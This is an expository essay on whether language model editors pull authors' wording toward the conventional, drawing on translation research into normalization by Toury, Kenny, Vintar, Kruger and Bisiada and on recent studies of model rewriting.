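# Do language model editors normalize authors toward the statistical mainstream?

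## What would it mean for an editor to normalize an author?

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. People use these models, through chatbots and word processors, to revise their writing, and a model used this way is a *model editor*. *Normalization* means replacing unusual wording with wording that is conventional in the language or in that kind of text. Translation scholars have tested for about thirty years whether human translators normalize the authors they translate. The same question now arises for model editors, which are used on a great deal of writing. David Deming, an economist who wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) with OpenAI researchers, reported in *chatgpt really does offer mundane* that 10.6% of all ChatGPT messages were requests to edit or critique supplied text, and another 4.5% were requests for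 translation. Together these make up more than half of all writing requests, so people who use ChatGPT for writing more often bring an existing text than ask for a new one.

*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) describes correction systems that tag the faulty words in a sentence and repair only those. A chatbot ordinarily generates the whole passage again, so an author's word stays only if the model reproduces it. The model can therefore drop a word without first identifying it as an error.

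*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) compared edits that people and models made to arguments. The models often scattered many changes over the text and tended to shift its meaning notably, while people grouped interdependent changes into self-contained edits and kept the meaning. An author can accept or refuse self-contained edits one at a time, which is much harder when the changes are scattered and difficult to separate.

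### How much change a request allows

Human editors distinguish between levels of intervention. *Professional Editorial Standards 2024*, from the national association Editors Canada, defines copy editing as correcting spelling, grammar, punctuation and usage, and keeping the text consistent. Stylistic editing goes further by clarifying meaning, improving flow and refining the language, but the editor should still "change only what is required". Editors Canada places rewriting, which means writing new material based on supplied content, outside the editing standards. It also expects editors to agree on the level of intervention with the client before starting, a step that is missing when someone sends a chatbot a one-line request.

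"Correct the grammar" is the narrowest of the common requests. Researchers call this task minimal-edit correction, in which the program makes only the changes that a text needs to be grammatical and free of errors. They contrast it with fluency-edit correction, which continues until the text reads like the work of a fluent native writer. Staruch and colleagues explain that tests of minimal editing penalize a wrong change more heavily than a missed error, and that language models do comparatively badly on them because they overcorrect. One remedy is to state the limits explicitly in the prompt. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) includes a prompt with a long list of error types, followed by instructions to make the smallest possible edit, leave style alone and return a faultless sentence unchanged.

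"Polish" is vaguer, because it can mean the whole range of edits or only one modest kind. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) sorts people's reasons for polishing academic text into five categories. The one labelled "Language Polishing" covers only fixing grammatical errors, and requests to make a paragraph flow more naturally belong to a separate category. Some products instead let users choose the kind of edit from a menu. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* describes separate commands for Proofread and Rewrite, with Friendly, Professional and Concise versions of Rewrite. Someone who clicks "Professional" has asked for more conventional prose and has little reason to object to getting it.

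A model's edits may not match what a request permits, and the evidence so far is that the wording of the request has less influence than one might expect. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and measured 13 features of style before and after. The features moved by 1.11 standard deviations on average when the prompt was to "improve" a story while preserving its meaning, and by 1.16 when it was simply to "rewrite" the story. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average to 0.76, which is still a large change.

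*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower requests on 86 student essays from 2021. Models asked to make only minimal edits still cut pronoun use by 31 to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. The models were also given an expert's comments on each essay, so the request was not purely for minimal edits, but the students had revised with the same comments.

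### Marked choices and errors

Suppose an author writes "The kettle sulked on the hob" and a model editor changes it to "The kettle simmered on the stove". The original has no grammar or spelling errors, and a copy editor would leave it alone. But "sulked" is a *marked* word choice, meaning a word or phrase that departs from what most writers would use in that place. Most writers would say that a kettle boiled, whistled or simmered.

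Linguists have used "marked" in many other ways. Haspelmath (2006), in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, counts twelve senses, including having an ending (the English past tense is "marked" by *-ed*), being hard to pronounce and being rare in texts. He would drop the term and have people write "rare" or "frequent" when they mean it. That is good advice when only a word's overall frequency matters. In the kettle example, though, "sulked" is not an especially rare verb overall. It is rare after "kettle", and "marked" is a convenient word for being rare in a particular place.

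"Hob" is the everyday British word for the top of a cooker. A British reader will not notice it, but an American reader may stop at it. Whether a word stands out as unusual therefore depends on whose writing is taken as the standard. An editor that changes "hob" to "stove" applies the American standard without leaving that choice to the author.

Some marked choices are also *idiosyncratic*, meaning characteristic of one author. A single sentence cannot establish this. If the writer of the kettle sentence also describes a petulant boiler and a staircase that bears grudges, then "sulked" is idiosyncratic, whereas "hob" is not, because millions of people use it. Much of what distinguishes one writer from another is less conspicuous. Van Nuenen points out that researchers who attribute disputed texts to authors rely on vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation as fairly stable individual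 signatures. How often someone writes "can't" instead of "cannot", or uses a comma, is part of their voice (the pattern of choices that makes a text recognizable as theirs), even though no single comma would stand out.

An error also departs from what most writers would do, so unusualness alone cannot separate it from a marked choice. In *Lexical Analysis*, the linguist Patrick Hanks distinguishes rules for using words normally from rules for exploiting those norms in metaphor and other creative language, according to a summary by EURALEX (2013), the European lexicographers' association. "Sulked" is an exploitation that works because the reader knows what sort of creature normally sulks. "The kettle sulk on the hob" breaks a norm to no effect, and an author who saw it in print would want it changed. A rough test for an error is whether the author would disown the wording once someone pointed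 it out.

The test depends on the author's intent, which is not always clear from the text. Editors Canada lists "doggy-dog world", for "dog-eat-dog world", among the errors a copy editor should correct. It is surely an error in a business report, but in a column about spaniels it is probably a joke. Even a careful definition of error can include choices. The minimal-edit prompt in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* gives changing "color" to "colour" as an example of a spelling correction, and changing an exclamation mark to a full stop as an example of a punctuation correction. The first change would be wrong for an American author, and the second may only make the author sound less excited.

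A change nobody asked for may be a needed correction rather than normalization. Staruch and colleagues asked the model Llama 3.1 70B only to restore normal spacing in sentences that human annotators had already corrected, but in one collection it also made other changes to 6.5% of the sentences. The researchers checked all 284 of these by hand. In 81% the change was necessary, usually because the annotators had missed an error. In 13% the model had failed to fix the problem or had made a new one, and in only 3% was the change optional because the original was acceptable. The sentences came largely from people learning English, who make more errors than practised writers do. A practised writer's prose would need fewer corrections, so a larger share of the model's edits would alter the writer's choices.

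### Four things "mainstream" can mean

The complaint that model editors pull writing toward the mainstream can refer to four changes in a text, which do not have to occur together.

The simplest form of normalization is a shift to words that are more frequent in the language at large. Some human editorial advice encourages this shift. The US government's *Plain Language Guide Series*, for example, recommends familiar words over unusual ones, such as "begin" or "start" instead of "commence" and "help" instead of "assist".

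Another is a shift to words that are more *predictable* in their context. This is usually measured by surprisal, minus the logarithm of a word's probability given its surroundings. With logarithms to base 2, a word that had a one in eight chance of appearing has a surprisal of three bits, and a word that was certain to appear has none. Frequency and predictability often go together, but not always. "Fro" is a rare word, but after "to and" it is almost certain. "Thought" is a much more common verb than "simmered", but "The kettle thought on the hob" is a much stranger sentence than "The kettle simmered on the hob". When an editor changes "sulked" to "simmered", one fairly uncommon verb replaces another, so word frequency changes little and almost all the gain is in predictability.

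Moving toward the mainstream can also mean moving toward one conventional *register*, the variety of language that people expect on a certain kind of occasion. "Utilize" is a rarer word than "use". In *Utilize vs. Use*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tells writers to avoid "utilize", but concedes that it is common in scientific writing and that writers think it sounds more professional. In an official sentence about utilizing existing resources, it may well be the more expected word. An editor that changes "use" to "utilize" there moves away from common vocabulary and toward the mainstream of official prose. An editor trained on plain-language advice would make the opposite change and would also be normalizing. Moving toward a more formal register can also make wording less predictable. In a text message between friends, a reader may expect "gonna", and changing it to "going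 to" makes the message more formal and slightly odd.

The last meaning is that different authors' texts become more alike. Translation scholars call this leveling out, and it is independent of the direction in which the average moves. Suppose that three authors use 10, 20 and 30 contractions per thousand words. An editor that removes five per thousand words from each makes everyone more formal but leaves the differences between them unchanged. If the editor instead brings all three to 20, the average stays the same, but nobody can tell the authors apart by their contractions. Because leveling out is a change in the differences between authors, one before-and-after pair cannot reveal it, and detecting it requires texts from many authors.

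Real edits can also normalize an author in one sense but not in another. In van Nuenen's study, asking a model to improve a story made words 8.5% longer on average and raised a measure of lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is, corrected for the length of the text) by 53%. This is evidence against normalization if the term means reducing prose to a small stock of plain words. But the rewritten stories were also more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model that van Nuenen used to measure predictability. GPT-5.4 altered the 13 style features least, by 0.60 standard deviations on average, but increased predictability most, by 1.18. Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the features most, by 1.45, but increased predictability least, by 0.19. Which of the two normalizes authors more therefore depends on the meaning of the term. GPT-2 is also only one possible standard of predictability, and choosing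 a standard is a separate measurement problem.

### Where a pull could come from

Developers usually train a chatbot's model in three stages, and a tendency to normalize could enter at any of them.

They begin with prediction. The model processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts it so that it gives a higher probability to each word that actually came next. This by itself is a weaker reason to expect normalization than it may appear. The text includes novelists as well as press officers, and a good predictor will have picked up that after a page of resentful furniture a sulking kettle is not so unlikely. If the program then draws its words in proportion to their probabilities, unusual ones should turn up about as often as they do in human writing. Users and developers can also set the program to favour the likeliest words, through a setting called temperature, and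 that does suppress the unusual ones. It does not seem to explain the stylistic changes described above, though. When van Nuenen repeated the rewriting of 50 stories at three temperatures, from zero upward, the profile of changes across the features was nearly identical, with correlations above 0.96. (A correlation of this kind shows that the same features changed in the same proportions, and leaves open whether they changed as much.)

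In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests paired with good responses. The model learns from these, among other things, how to respond to "polish this". Staruch and colleagues attribute overcorrection to both stages, because prediction favours fluent text and instruction tuning leaves the model free to produce it. They did not test this explanation directly, but their experiments do show that the choice of examples matters. When they trained a model, Gemma 2, on sentences with errors and their corrections, 61% of the changes it went on to make were right. Adding correct sentences that the model had to return unchanged raised the figure to 69%, and adding more of them raised it to 71%. Meanwhile, the share of errors it caught fell from 59% to 53%.

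The final stage is preference optimization. People choose the better of alternative answers, and developers train the model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. This training commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version of the model. The person choosing between two edits is seldom the author of the text, and so can't tell whether an unusual phrase, such as one about a sulking kettle, was deliberate. If judges even slightly prefer familiar-sounding prose, this stage could train the model to favor it consistently.

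### The claim under test

The claim has three testable parts. First, when asked to polish a text, current model editors replace correct but unusual wording with wording that is more predictable in context more often than they do the reverse. Second, texts by different authors differ less from one another after editing than before. Third, both effects are stronger in a model after preference optimization than in the same model before it.

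The first part is false if edited texts are no more predictable than their originals once the correction of errors is set aside. The second is false if authors differ from one another as much after editing as before, even if they all become more formal. The third is false if the earlier version of the model normalizes just as much when given the same texts and request. The claim does not require that words become more common, so a finding that model editors prefer "utilize" to "use" would not count against it. The claim would be much weaker, however, if human editors given the same request normalized authors to the same degree.

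## What has translation research found about normalization?

A translator, like an editor, turns someone else's text into a new one that should preserve its meaning. Both can keep an author's unusual phrase or replace it with a more common one. Étienne Dolet, a French printer and translator, told translators in 1540 to avoid unusual words and expressions, as Chesterman recounts in *Hypotheses about translation universals*. Modern researchers instead study what translators actually do.

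### The hypothesis of translation universals

In papers written between 1975 and 1980, Gideon Toury of Tel Aviv University used the phrase "universals of translational behaviour" for tendencies that appear regardless of translator, language or genre. His example was explicitation, spelling out what the source text left implicit. A translator might turn "It was raining; she stayed in" into the equivalent of "She stayed in because it was raining", which states the implied cause.

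Mona Baker turned the idea into a research program in 1993. She defined universals as features that typically occur in translated text and are "not the result of interference from specific linguistic systems" (quoted in Laviosa and Liu, *Translation Universals*). Traces of French word order in an English translation of a French novel would therefore not count as evidence, because they come from French. Baker also proposed testing the idea on corpora, which are large searchable collections of text. By 1996 she had reduced six overlapping candidates to four: explicitation, simplification, normalization and leveling out. Corpas Pastor, Mitkov and colleagues (2008) call leveling out "convergence" in *Translation universals*.

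Baker's definition of normalization covers translators who exaggerate what is typical of the language they are writing in, so a normalized text can use a typical feature more often than texts originally written in that language. The translation scholar Dorothy Kenny (1998) notes in *Creatures of Habit?* that Toury found an example in Hebrew. Hebrew writers use many binomials (fixed pairs of words, often near-synonyms), and translators into Hebrew used even more.

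Toury later stopped speaking of universals and proposed "laws", by which he meant statements of probability that depend on circumstances. His law of growing standardization, as stated in *Descriptive Translation Studies* (Toury, 2012), is that translators tend to convert the textemes of the source into repertoremes of the target language. A *repertoreme* is any ready-made option that a language or culture offers, such as a familiar phrase. It becomes a *texteme* when an author uses it in a text and its relations with the words around it give it a special function there.

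Toury illustrates this with the lawn in *The Great Gatsby*, which starts at the beach and runs toward the front door, jumping over sundials and brick walks, until it reaches the house and goes "drifting up the side in bright vines". "Drifting up" is an ordinary English phrase, but writers seldom use it about lawns or vines. It works here because the lawn still has some momentum from its run. The German translator wrote *emporrankte*, which describes how climbing plants grow. The Hebrew translator also had the lawn climb, and the French translator had it go up as if carried away. Toury judged all three wordings to be more usual with "lawn" and "vines" than "drifting up" is. *Emporranken* is not a common verb in German, but readers expect it in a description of vines.

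Toury attached conditions to the law. For example, translators conform more when translation has a marginal position in the receiving culture. He also suspected that limits of memory contribute, since a pattern that runs through a long text is harder to keep in mind than the phrase being translated. But he thought that people could learn to resist the tendency. After he published examples of two empty Hebrew connecting words that translators from English kept inserting, many of his former students who had become translators virtually stopped using them.

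By contrast, his second law, the law of interference, holds that features of the source text tend to carry over into the translation. Some of these are foreign to the target language, and others are normal in it but appear too often. A translated sentence may therefore be odd because the translator preserved the author's oddity or because the translator followed the author's language too closely, and a count of unusual wording will include both kinds of oddity.

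### Two comparisons that can disagree

Researchers can compare a translation with its source or with texts originally written in the target language. Chesterman calls the differences they look for in the first comparison S-universals (S for source) and those in the second T-universals (T for target). He complains that scholars have used "normalization", "standardization", "conventionalization" and several other words for both, which makes their results hard to compare. AIETI's *Normalization*, an encyclopedia entry from a translation studies association, notes that "normalization" can mean either a translator's choice to adapt a text or a pattern of frequencies found later in a corpus.

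Whether translations appear to have a more or less varied vocabulary depends on what they are compared with. Baker's early list included a tendency for translators to avoid repetitions in the source. The novelist Milan Kundera complained that translators of his books did this and also tried to enrich his simple vocabulary. Such a translation has a more varied vocabulary than its source. But in the first large test of simplification, in 1996, Sara Laviosa compared newspaper articles and narrative prose translated into English with similar texts originally written in English. In both genres, the translations had a narrower range of vocabulary, relied more on high-frequency words and repeated those words more often.

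The two findings are compatible, because a translator can replace Kundera's fourth "went" with "proceeded" and still use fewer different words than a novelist who writes in English from the start. Van Nuenen's language models did something close to what Kundera describes when they raised the lexical diversity of the stories they rewrote. A researcher who had only the finished stories and compared them with another collection could have reached a different conclusion about the same edits.

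Another weakness of comparing translations with untranslated texts is that the two collections must match in everything except translation, and they rarely do. Publishers do not choose foreign books to translate at random. Laviosa and Liu point out that the method also does not control for the influence of the source language. Later researchers have tried to address this by adding the source texts to the design, or by using statistical models that treat translation as only one of several possible influences.

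Studies of translation have found mixed evidence for normalization. Silvia Bernardini and Adriano Ferraresi studied Italian texts about computing and found that translators used fewer English loanwords than Italian authors did, even though they were translating from English, which supports normalization. Richard Xiao and Guanrong Dai compared lexical and grammatical features of translated and native Chinese. They found support for explicitation and partial support for simplification, but none for normalization. Feng, Crezee and Grant (2018) found that business texts translated from Chinese into English contained too few idioms and fixed word combinations and too many free ones. They took this as evidence of simplification and explicitation. It is also evidence against normalization, because under normalization the translators would be expected to follow habitual English phrasing, and they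 departed from it.

### Kenny's search for creative words

Kenny's study is the closest precedent for a study of model editors, because she began with wording that an author had evidently invented and then examined what happened to it in translation. In 1997 and 1998 she built a corpus of fourteen German literary texts, most from the 1980s and 1990s, and their published English translations, with about a million words in each language. She used software to display each German passage beside its English translation, as she describes in *Die Übersetzung von usuellen und nicht usuellen Wortverbindungen vom Deutschen ins Englische*.

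Kenny first had to find the creative wording, and she wanted to avoid relying only on her own sense of what was odd. One method began with a list of all the German word forms in order of frequency. Newly coined words are usually among the forms that occur only once in a corpus, which are called *hapax legomena*. These forms also include misprints, names and thousands of established words, so she still had to pick out the creative ones. She also looked for forms that only one of the writers used. In *Lexical hide-and-seek*, Kenny (2000) assessed each search method by its precision (how much of what it retrieved was creative) and its recall (how much of the creative wording it retrieved).

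A search for rare words won't find unusual *collocations*, or word combinations, made up of ordinary words. To find these, Kenny examined the words around the noun *Auge* ("eye"), which occurs 1,159 times in its various forms in the German texts. With so many examples, she could see which combinations were routine and which were unusual.

A combination that occurs once in a million words may still be normal, however, so the next step was to consult a much larger reference corpus. In an example from Kenny's 1998 article, a character in Lesley Glaister's novel *Digging to Australia* gives the narrator a "three-cornered glance". Kenny searched about fifty million words of English and found sidelong, furtive and cursory glances, and three-cornered fights, contests and hats, but no three-cornered glance. The German translator had coined the compound *Dreiecksblick* ("triangle-glance"), although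 his editor had wanted something like "examined me furtively out of the corner of his eye". A search of about twenty million words of German suggested that the compound was as unexpected as the original, so the translator had not normalized the phrase.

For the main study, Kenny planned to judge the originals against German corpora held in Mannheim and the translations against the 100-million-word British National Corpus. A creative item counted as normalized if the translator had replaced it with a conventional English expression. Translators nearly always had to invent something to keep the creativity, because German coinages can seldom be translated directly into English. In *Ptičji pogled na leksikalno ustvarjalnost v slovenskih prevodih*, a Slovene study modeled on Kenny's methods, Vintar (2013) notes that a translator may make up for a lost coinage in another sentence, where a researcher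 checking the text item by item can miss it.

In *Lexis and creativity in translation*, Kenny (2001) reports that the translators normalized about 44% of the creative one-off words and 16% of the creative collocations with *Auge* ("eye"). Most examples in both groups were therefore not normalized, though their English versions were not necessarily as striking as the German.

Laviosa and Liu mention that wordplay and the new words that German easily forms by derivation are particularly hard to render in English. A strange combination of ordinary words is easier to translate. In Elfriede Jelinek's novel *Lust*, a young man will "go to open his eyes wide" when he sees a new hairdo, as if he had to walk somewhere to do it. The translator used another odd phrase, "stare a wide open unlocked stare". Part of the 44%, and of the gap between the two figures, therefore comes from differences between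 the two languages. Laviosa and Liu add that the result also depended on what translators thought they had been hired to do.

Kenny's percentages alone don't establish a pull toward the conventional. She started with the most unusual wording in the German books, and almost any change to very unusual wording makes it more ordinary. A translator who altered phrases at random would appear to normalize on this test. To show a pull, a study must also count changes in the opposite direction, from plain German to surprising English. Linn Øverås did this for explicitation in 1998, using fiction translated between English and Norwegian. In both directions of translation, she found more places where translators made a link more explicit than places where they made it less so.

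Kenny's later analysis of verbs used with *Augen* ("eyes") contains examples of translators making the German plainer and of translators making it more vivid, though she did not set out to balance them. The German texts use nine verbs for opening one's eyes. The seven less common ones occur 18 times, and translators rendered 12 of those simply as "open", including both uses of *aufklappen*, a verb that suits a lid or a folding knife. Kenny attributes this partly to English, which seems to have fewer such verbs. Other translators added color. One character opened his eyes in German, but in English they "snapped open". Another's "went wide as saucers". These versions are livelier than the originals, but they are also stock phrases of English fiction, so a more vivid translation is not necessarily less conventional.

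### Sanitized translations

In her 1998 article, Kenny also suggested that translators often replace words that have a favorable or unfavorable coloring with more neutral ones, and that over a whole book these changes add up to what she called a "sanitised" version. Words can take on this coloring, which linguists call *semantic prosody*, from the words they usually appear with. "Set in" looks neutral, for example, but the things that set in tend to be unpleasant, such as rot, decay and rigor mortis. Readers may not notice the coloring consciously, and dictionaries may not record it.

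Her main example comes from Gerry Conlon's autobiography *Proved Innocent*. Conlon recalls taking his uncle's "giro", cashing it and losing the money on a dog race. In Britain a giro was a benefit payment to people who were unemployed or on very low incomes, and in the corpus Kenny consulted the word appeared near "scroungers", "handout" and "meths". In the German translation, Conlon steals his uncle's checkbook and writes himself a large check, so the uncle appears to have money in the bank instead of being on welfare.

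This is weak evidence for a general tendency, and Kenny herself called her ideas embryonic and her examples unrepresentative. She also thought that the translators had not understood "giro", in which case they misread the text rather than toned it down. But the example does show how a text can lose something that matters to its author, and that a count of rare words would not detect, while every sentence remains vivid and idiomatic.

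### Objections to "universal"

Juliane House, a linguist, argued in 2008 that there are no universals of translation and that the search for them is futile. Laviosa and Liu summarize her five reasons. Translation is a use of language, so universals of language already cover it. Every translation involves a particular pair of languages, so even a study of twenty pairs shows only what happens in those pairs. A tendency found in translation from English into German may be absent from German into English. Genre also matters, since German translators make popular science more explicit but do so less with economic texts. Finally, the prestige of a genre in the source language can affect both translations and texts written directly in the target language, which would make those texts a poor neutral standard for judging translations.

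Viktor Becher studied business texts translated between English and German. He assumed that every instance of explicitation has an ordinary cause in the grammar or vocabulary of the two languages or in the needs of the new readers, and concluded that his data supported this. If he is right, explicitation can be explained without a special tendency of translation. Chesterman is more sympathetic to the search for universals, but concedes that researchers can never examine all translations and that many supposedly universal claims are based on translations of literature or the Bible.

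These arguments are strong against the word "universal" but much weaker against a claim about how often particular translators normalized. Kenny's 44% still holds for the fourteen books it came from, even if translators of economic texts behave quite differently. The critics do show that the figure can't be applied to another genre or language pair without a new study, and that anyone who finds conventional wording in a translation should look for ordinary explanations first.

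Interference from the source language is one such explanation, and it often works against normalization. Anna Mauranen compared Finnish academic texts translated from English with texts written in Finnish. The translations had more of the phrases that organize an argument and guide the reader, but far fewer uses of *toisaalta*, a Finnish word that roughly means "on the other hand" and has no exact English counterpart. Sonja Tirkkonen-Condit has proposed that translations generally contain too few of the words and structures peculiar to the target language, because nothing in the source text prompts translators to use them. Normalization, as Baker defines it, would instead lead translators to overuse them.

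Another explanation is that translators conform because somebody expects them to. In the 1998 article, Kenny linked normalization to the market. Translations made up about 3% of book production in the United States, and editors knew their position was precarious. The editor who objected to *Dreiecksblick* was applying a norm of this kind. Bisiada argues in *Universals of editing and translation* that researchers cannot separate the translator's habits from the editor's using corpora of published translations. Haidee Kruger reached a compatible conclusion about the optional English word "that", as in "she said that she would come". Translators include it more often than other writers do, and she found that they do so largely to avoid the risk of misunderstanding rather than because of the source language.

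### Bold translators in Slovenia

Vintar's study is the best-known challenge to Kenny among those that used similar methods. She compared contemporary fiction translated into Slovene from English, French, German and Italian with novels written in Slovene. In each group she counted the words that occurred only once and were missing from Gigafida, a very large general corpus of Slovene. These made up on average 9.5% of the distinct words in the translations and 8.9% in the Slovene originals. The share was highest in translations from English, at 12.5%. Coinages in these translations included a family of words built on the Slovene for "Muggle", the term for non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. Vintar concluded that translators were at least as daring as authors in creating words.

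She was rightly cautious about the numbers. She attributed the translations' small lead mainly to scanning and processing errors and to foreign names, which a Slovene corpus is unlikely to contain. The English group also included three fantasy novels and a work of science fiction, genres in which translators can hardly avoid inventing words, and one of the translators was famous for inventing them.

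Some of her other counts point the opposite way. The suffix *-anje* turns Slovene verbs into nouns, somewhat as *-ing* does in English. Among words that appeared in only one book, she found 634 with this suffix in the Slovene originals, of which 38 (6%) were missing from the standard dictionary. The translations had 1,728, of which 27 (1.6%) were missing. The other two noun suffixes she examined produced too few new words to support a conclusion. Vintar also noticed that slang, colloquial words and dialect were scarcer in the translations, which she attributed to their foreign or fantastic settings.

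The study shows that translators coin words freely. It does not contradict Kenny, because the two made different comparisons. Vintar did not examine the creative wording of the foreign originals, which she lists as a gap. If a novel had 100 invented words and its translator invented only 50, the translation would look inventive beside a realistic Slovene novel, even though half of the author's inventions had been lost. Vintar also says Kenny found a strong predominance of normalization, which is hard to reconcile with Kenny's shares of 44% and 16%.

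### Machine translation

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, compared the output of the machine translation systems of the time with human text and found that its vocabulary was less varied. The systems tended to overuse patterns already frequent in their training data and underuse rarer ones. This is simplification in Baker's sense, and an editor that did the same would shrink its authors' vocabulary. But current language models are a different kind of system, and when they edit they mostly make vocabulary more varied, so the older result is a poor guide to them.

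Guerberof-Arenas and Toral studied creativity directly, defining it as novelty combined with acceptability. They had a short story by Kurt Vonnegut translated from English into Catalan and Dutch in three ways: by people working unaided, by people correcting a machine's draft, and by the machine alone. The machine was a neural translation system trained on literary texts. The unaided translations scored highest for creativity, followed by the corrected drafts and then the raw machine output, and all the reviewers agreed on this order.

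However, the machine gave literal solutions to problems that called for invention. This is closer to Toury's interference than to his standardization, because a literal translation keeps too much of the source. Editing stays within one language, so the most literal edit would return the author's sentence unchanged. The literalness that makes a system an uncreative translator would therefore make it harmless as an editor.

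The middle result may be more relevant to writers. Translators who corrected a machine draft produced less creative work than those who worked from the original alone, and Guerberof-Arenas and Toral concluded that the draft had constrained them. An author who gets a polished paragraph from a chatbot and then tries to make it lively again is in much the same position as these translators.

### From translation to editing

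Researchers can compare an edited text with its original in almost the same way as a translation with its source, and the comparison is easier. Kenny had to decide whether an English phrase was as odd as a German one, using different reference corpora for the two languages. An edited text and its original are in the same language, so researchers can judge both by one standard. They can also take Øverås's precaution of counting changes that make wording less conventional as well as those that make it more conventional.

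Kenny's percentages do not carry over to editing, because a translator has to replace every word and an editor can leave words unchanged. Some German coinages have no good English equivalent, so a translator who writes something conventional instead may have had little choice. An editor who finds "sulked" in a sentence about a kettle can simply keep it. Normalizing 44% of an author's inventions would therefore be a much worse record for a model editor than for a translator.

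Explanations that depend on using two languages do not apply to editing within one language either. Haidee Kruger and Bertus van Rooy found that translated English and the English of non-native writers are both more formal and more explicit than comparable native writing. They attributed this to the extra effort of keeping two languages active, and possibly also to writers conforming too strictly to what they took to be standard English. Editing an English text in English does not require that extra effort. But excessive deference to a supposed standard could affect any kind of editor, as could a translator's wish to avoid misunderstanding or a publisher's preference for smooth prose.

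Translators' habits also vary more than a single model's might. In the fourteen books of Kenny's corpus, translators used "shut" 46 times for closing one's eyes. John Brownjohn accounted for two thirds of those uses, while the others generally preferred "close". If one model had revised all fourteen books, its usual choice between the two words could have spread through every book, even if that choice was no more conventional than Brownjohn's.

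## Do human editors normalize too?

A model editor that makes a story more conventional may be doing only what a human copy editor would have done, so judging models fairly requires comparing them with human editors.

Some translation scholars think all such work has similar effects. Chesterman suggested that the tendencies found in translation might appear in any "constrained communication", including writing in a second language, reporting what someone else said, and journalism. In *Descriptive translation studies and the use of corpora*, Ulrych and Murphy (2008) applied the idea to texts edited by someone other than the author. They called these texts "mediated" because someone reworks them for a particular audience, and proposed replacing translation universals with *mediation universals*.

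The proposal is plausible because several explanations of translators' behavior, reviewed by Anselmi in *The Editing of Non-native Texts and Translation*, do not depend on a second language. Sandra Halverson argued that translators are drawn to the words and structures most prominent in their minds. An editor replacing "sulked" could be drawn to familiar verbs in the same way. Anthony Pym argued that translators avoid risks when nobody rewards them for taking any. This explanation fits editors less well because, as Bisiada points out, readers who misunderstand a text blame its author or translator rather than its editor.

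If mediation universals exist, edited texts should share features with translations that unedited texts lack. Testing this requires unedited texts, but Bisiada objects that hardly any texts count as unedited under the definition of mediation. Nearly all newspapers, journals and books have been edited, so researchers need manuscripts, which publishers seldom release.

### Kruger's two tests

In *A corpus-based study of the mediation effect in translated and edited language* (2012), Haidee Kruger compared three collections of English: translations from Afrikaans, texts written in English and edited by professionals, and unedited English texts. The collections totaled 1.2 million words of academic, instructional, popular and news writing. She measured features that scholars had linked to the universals. Her measures of explicitation included the optional "that" and full forms such as "do not"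 instead of "don't". She measured normalization by coinages, loanwords and recurrent phrases, and simplification by lexical diversity and word length.

Kruger found almost no effects common to translation and editing. Translators favored explicit and standardized language, while editors made word combinations more varied. She suggested that the difference arises partly because translators have to produce a new text, while editors work on an existing one.

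Five years later, in *The effects of editorial intervention*, Kruger compared untranslated English texts with their edited versions. This time she found that editing had significant effects on explicitness, conventionality and simplicity. According to the summary in *Linguistic profiles of translation manuscripts and edited translations* (Serbina, Bisiada and Neumann, 2021), the editors of the 208 texts preferred explicit constructions without redundancy, which are common in formal writing. This preference was clearest in popular writing, where readers expect something more informal. But the editors also reduced the use of the most frequent three-word sequences, so by that measure the edited texts contained less stock phrasing than the drafts.

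The two results are compatible because the 2012 study tested whether editing makes a text resemble a translation, while the later one tested whether editing changes a text at all. An editor who varies an author's stock phrases changes the text without making it more like a typical translation.

A *paired design*, which compares each text with its own edited version, is also more sensitive than a comparison of group averages. Suppose sentences average 28 words in an academic article, 20 in a news report and 12 in a set of instructions, and an editor shortens each average by two words. The group average falls from 20 to 18. Because the texts differ from each other by up to 16 words, a researcher comparing the group averages could easily attribute that fall to chance. A researcher who compares each text with its own draft finds the same two-word fall in all three. According to Bisiada, Kruger's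 2012 corpus contained edited and unedited versions of the same texts, but Kruger compared them as whole collections.

Kruger concluded that researchers should also compare translators' manuscripts with the edited versions, to find out how much of what scholars attribute to translators is editors' work.

### German business articles

Bisiada obtained 27 such manuscripts, about 107,000 words in all, from a translation company in Cologne. They were German translations of Harvard Business Review articles. He compared them with the edited versions that the Review's German sister magazine published, and with 27 articles that other authors wrote in German for the sister magazine.

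| Feature | Translations before editing | The same translations after editing | Edited articles written in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words missing from a large reference corpus, per 10,000 | 4.84 | 4.36 | 18.53 |
| Very rare words, per 10,000 | 5.44 | 4.52 | 11.77 |
| Somewhat less rare words, per 10,000 | 2.42 | 3.07 | 7.65 |
| Common three-word sequences, per 1,000 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 2.11 |
| Lexical diversity (maximum 1) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
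| Words per sentence | 17.96 | 16.68 | 15.91 |
| Letters per word | 6.13 | 6.15 | 6.14 |

For the rare words, Bisiada adapted Kenny's method by using a spell-checking dictionary to discard established words before consulting a reference corpus. Words missing from that corpus became about 10% less frequent after editing, but the drop was not statistically significant, and somewhat less rare words became more frequent. The test was unlikely to detect a small effect because it treated the manuscripts and the published versions as unrelated groups, and the frequency of words missing from the corpus varied between articles by far more than the half a word per 10,000 that editing removed.

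These before-and-after texts are also translations, and the translators had left the editors few unusual words to remove. The articles written in German had almost four times as many, including *Lächelanordnungen* ("orders to smile") and *Abwarter* ("someone who hangs back and waits"). Editors at the same magazine had worked on these articles and evidently let such words through. Bisiada suspects that they give authors more freedom than they give translators. However, he had no manuscripts of the German articles, so the editors may have removed other invented words that he could not see.

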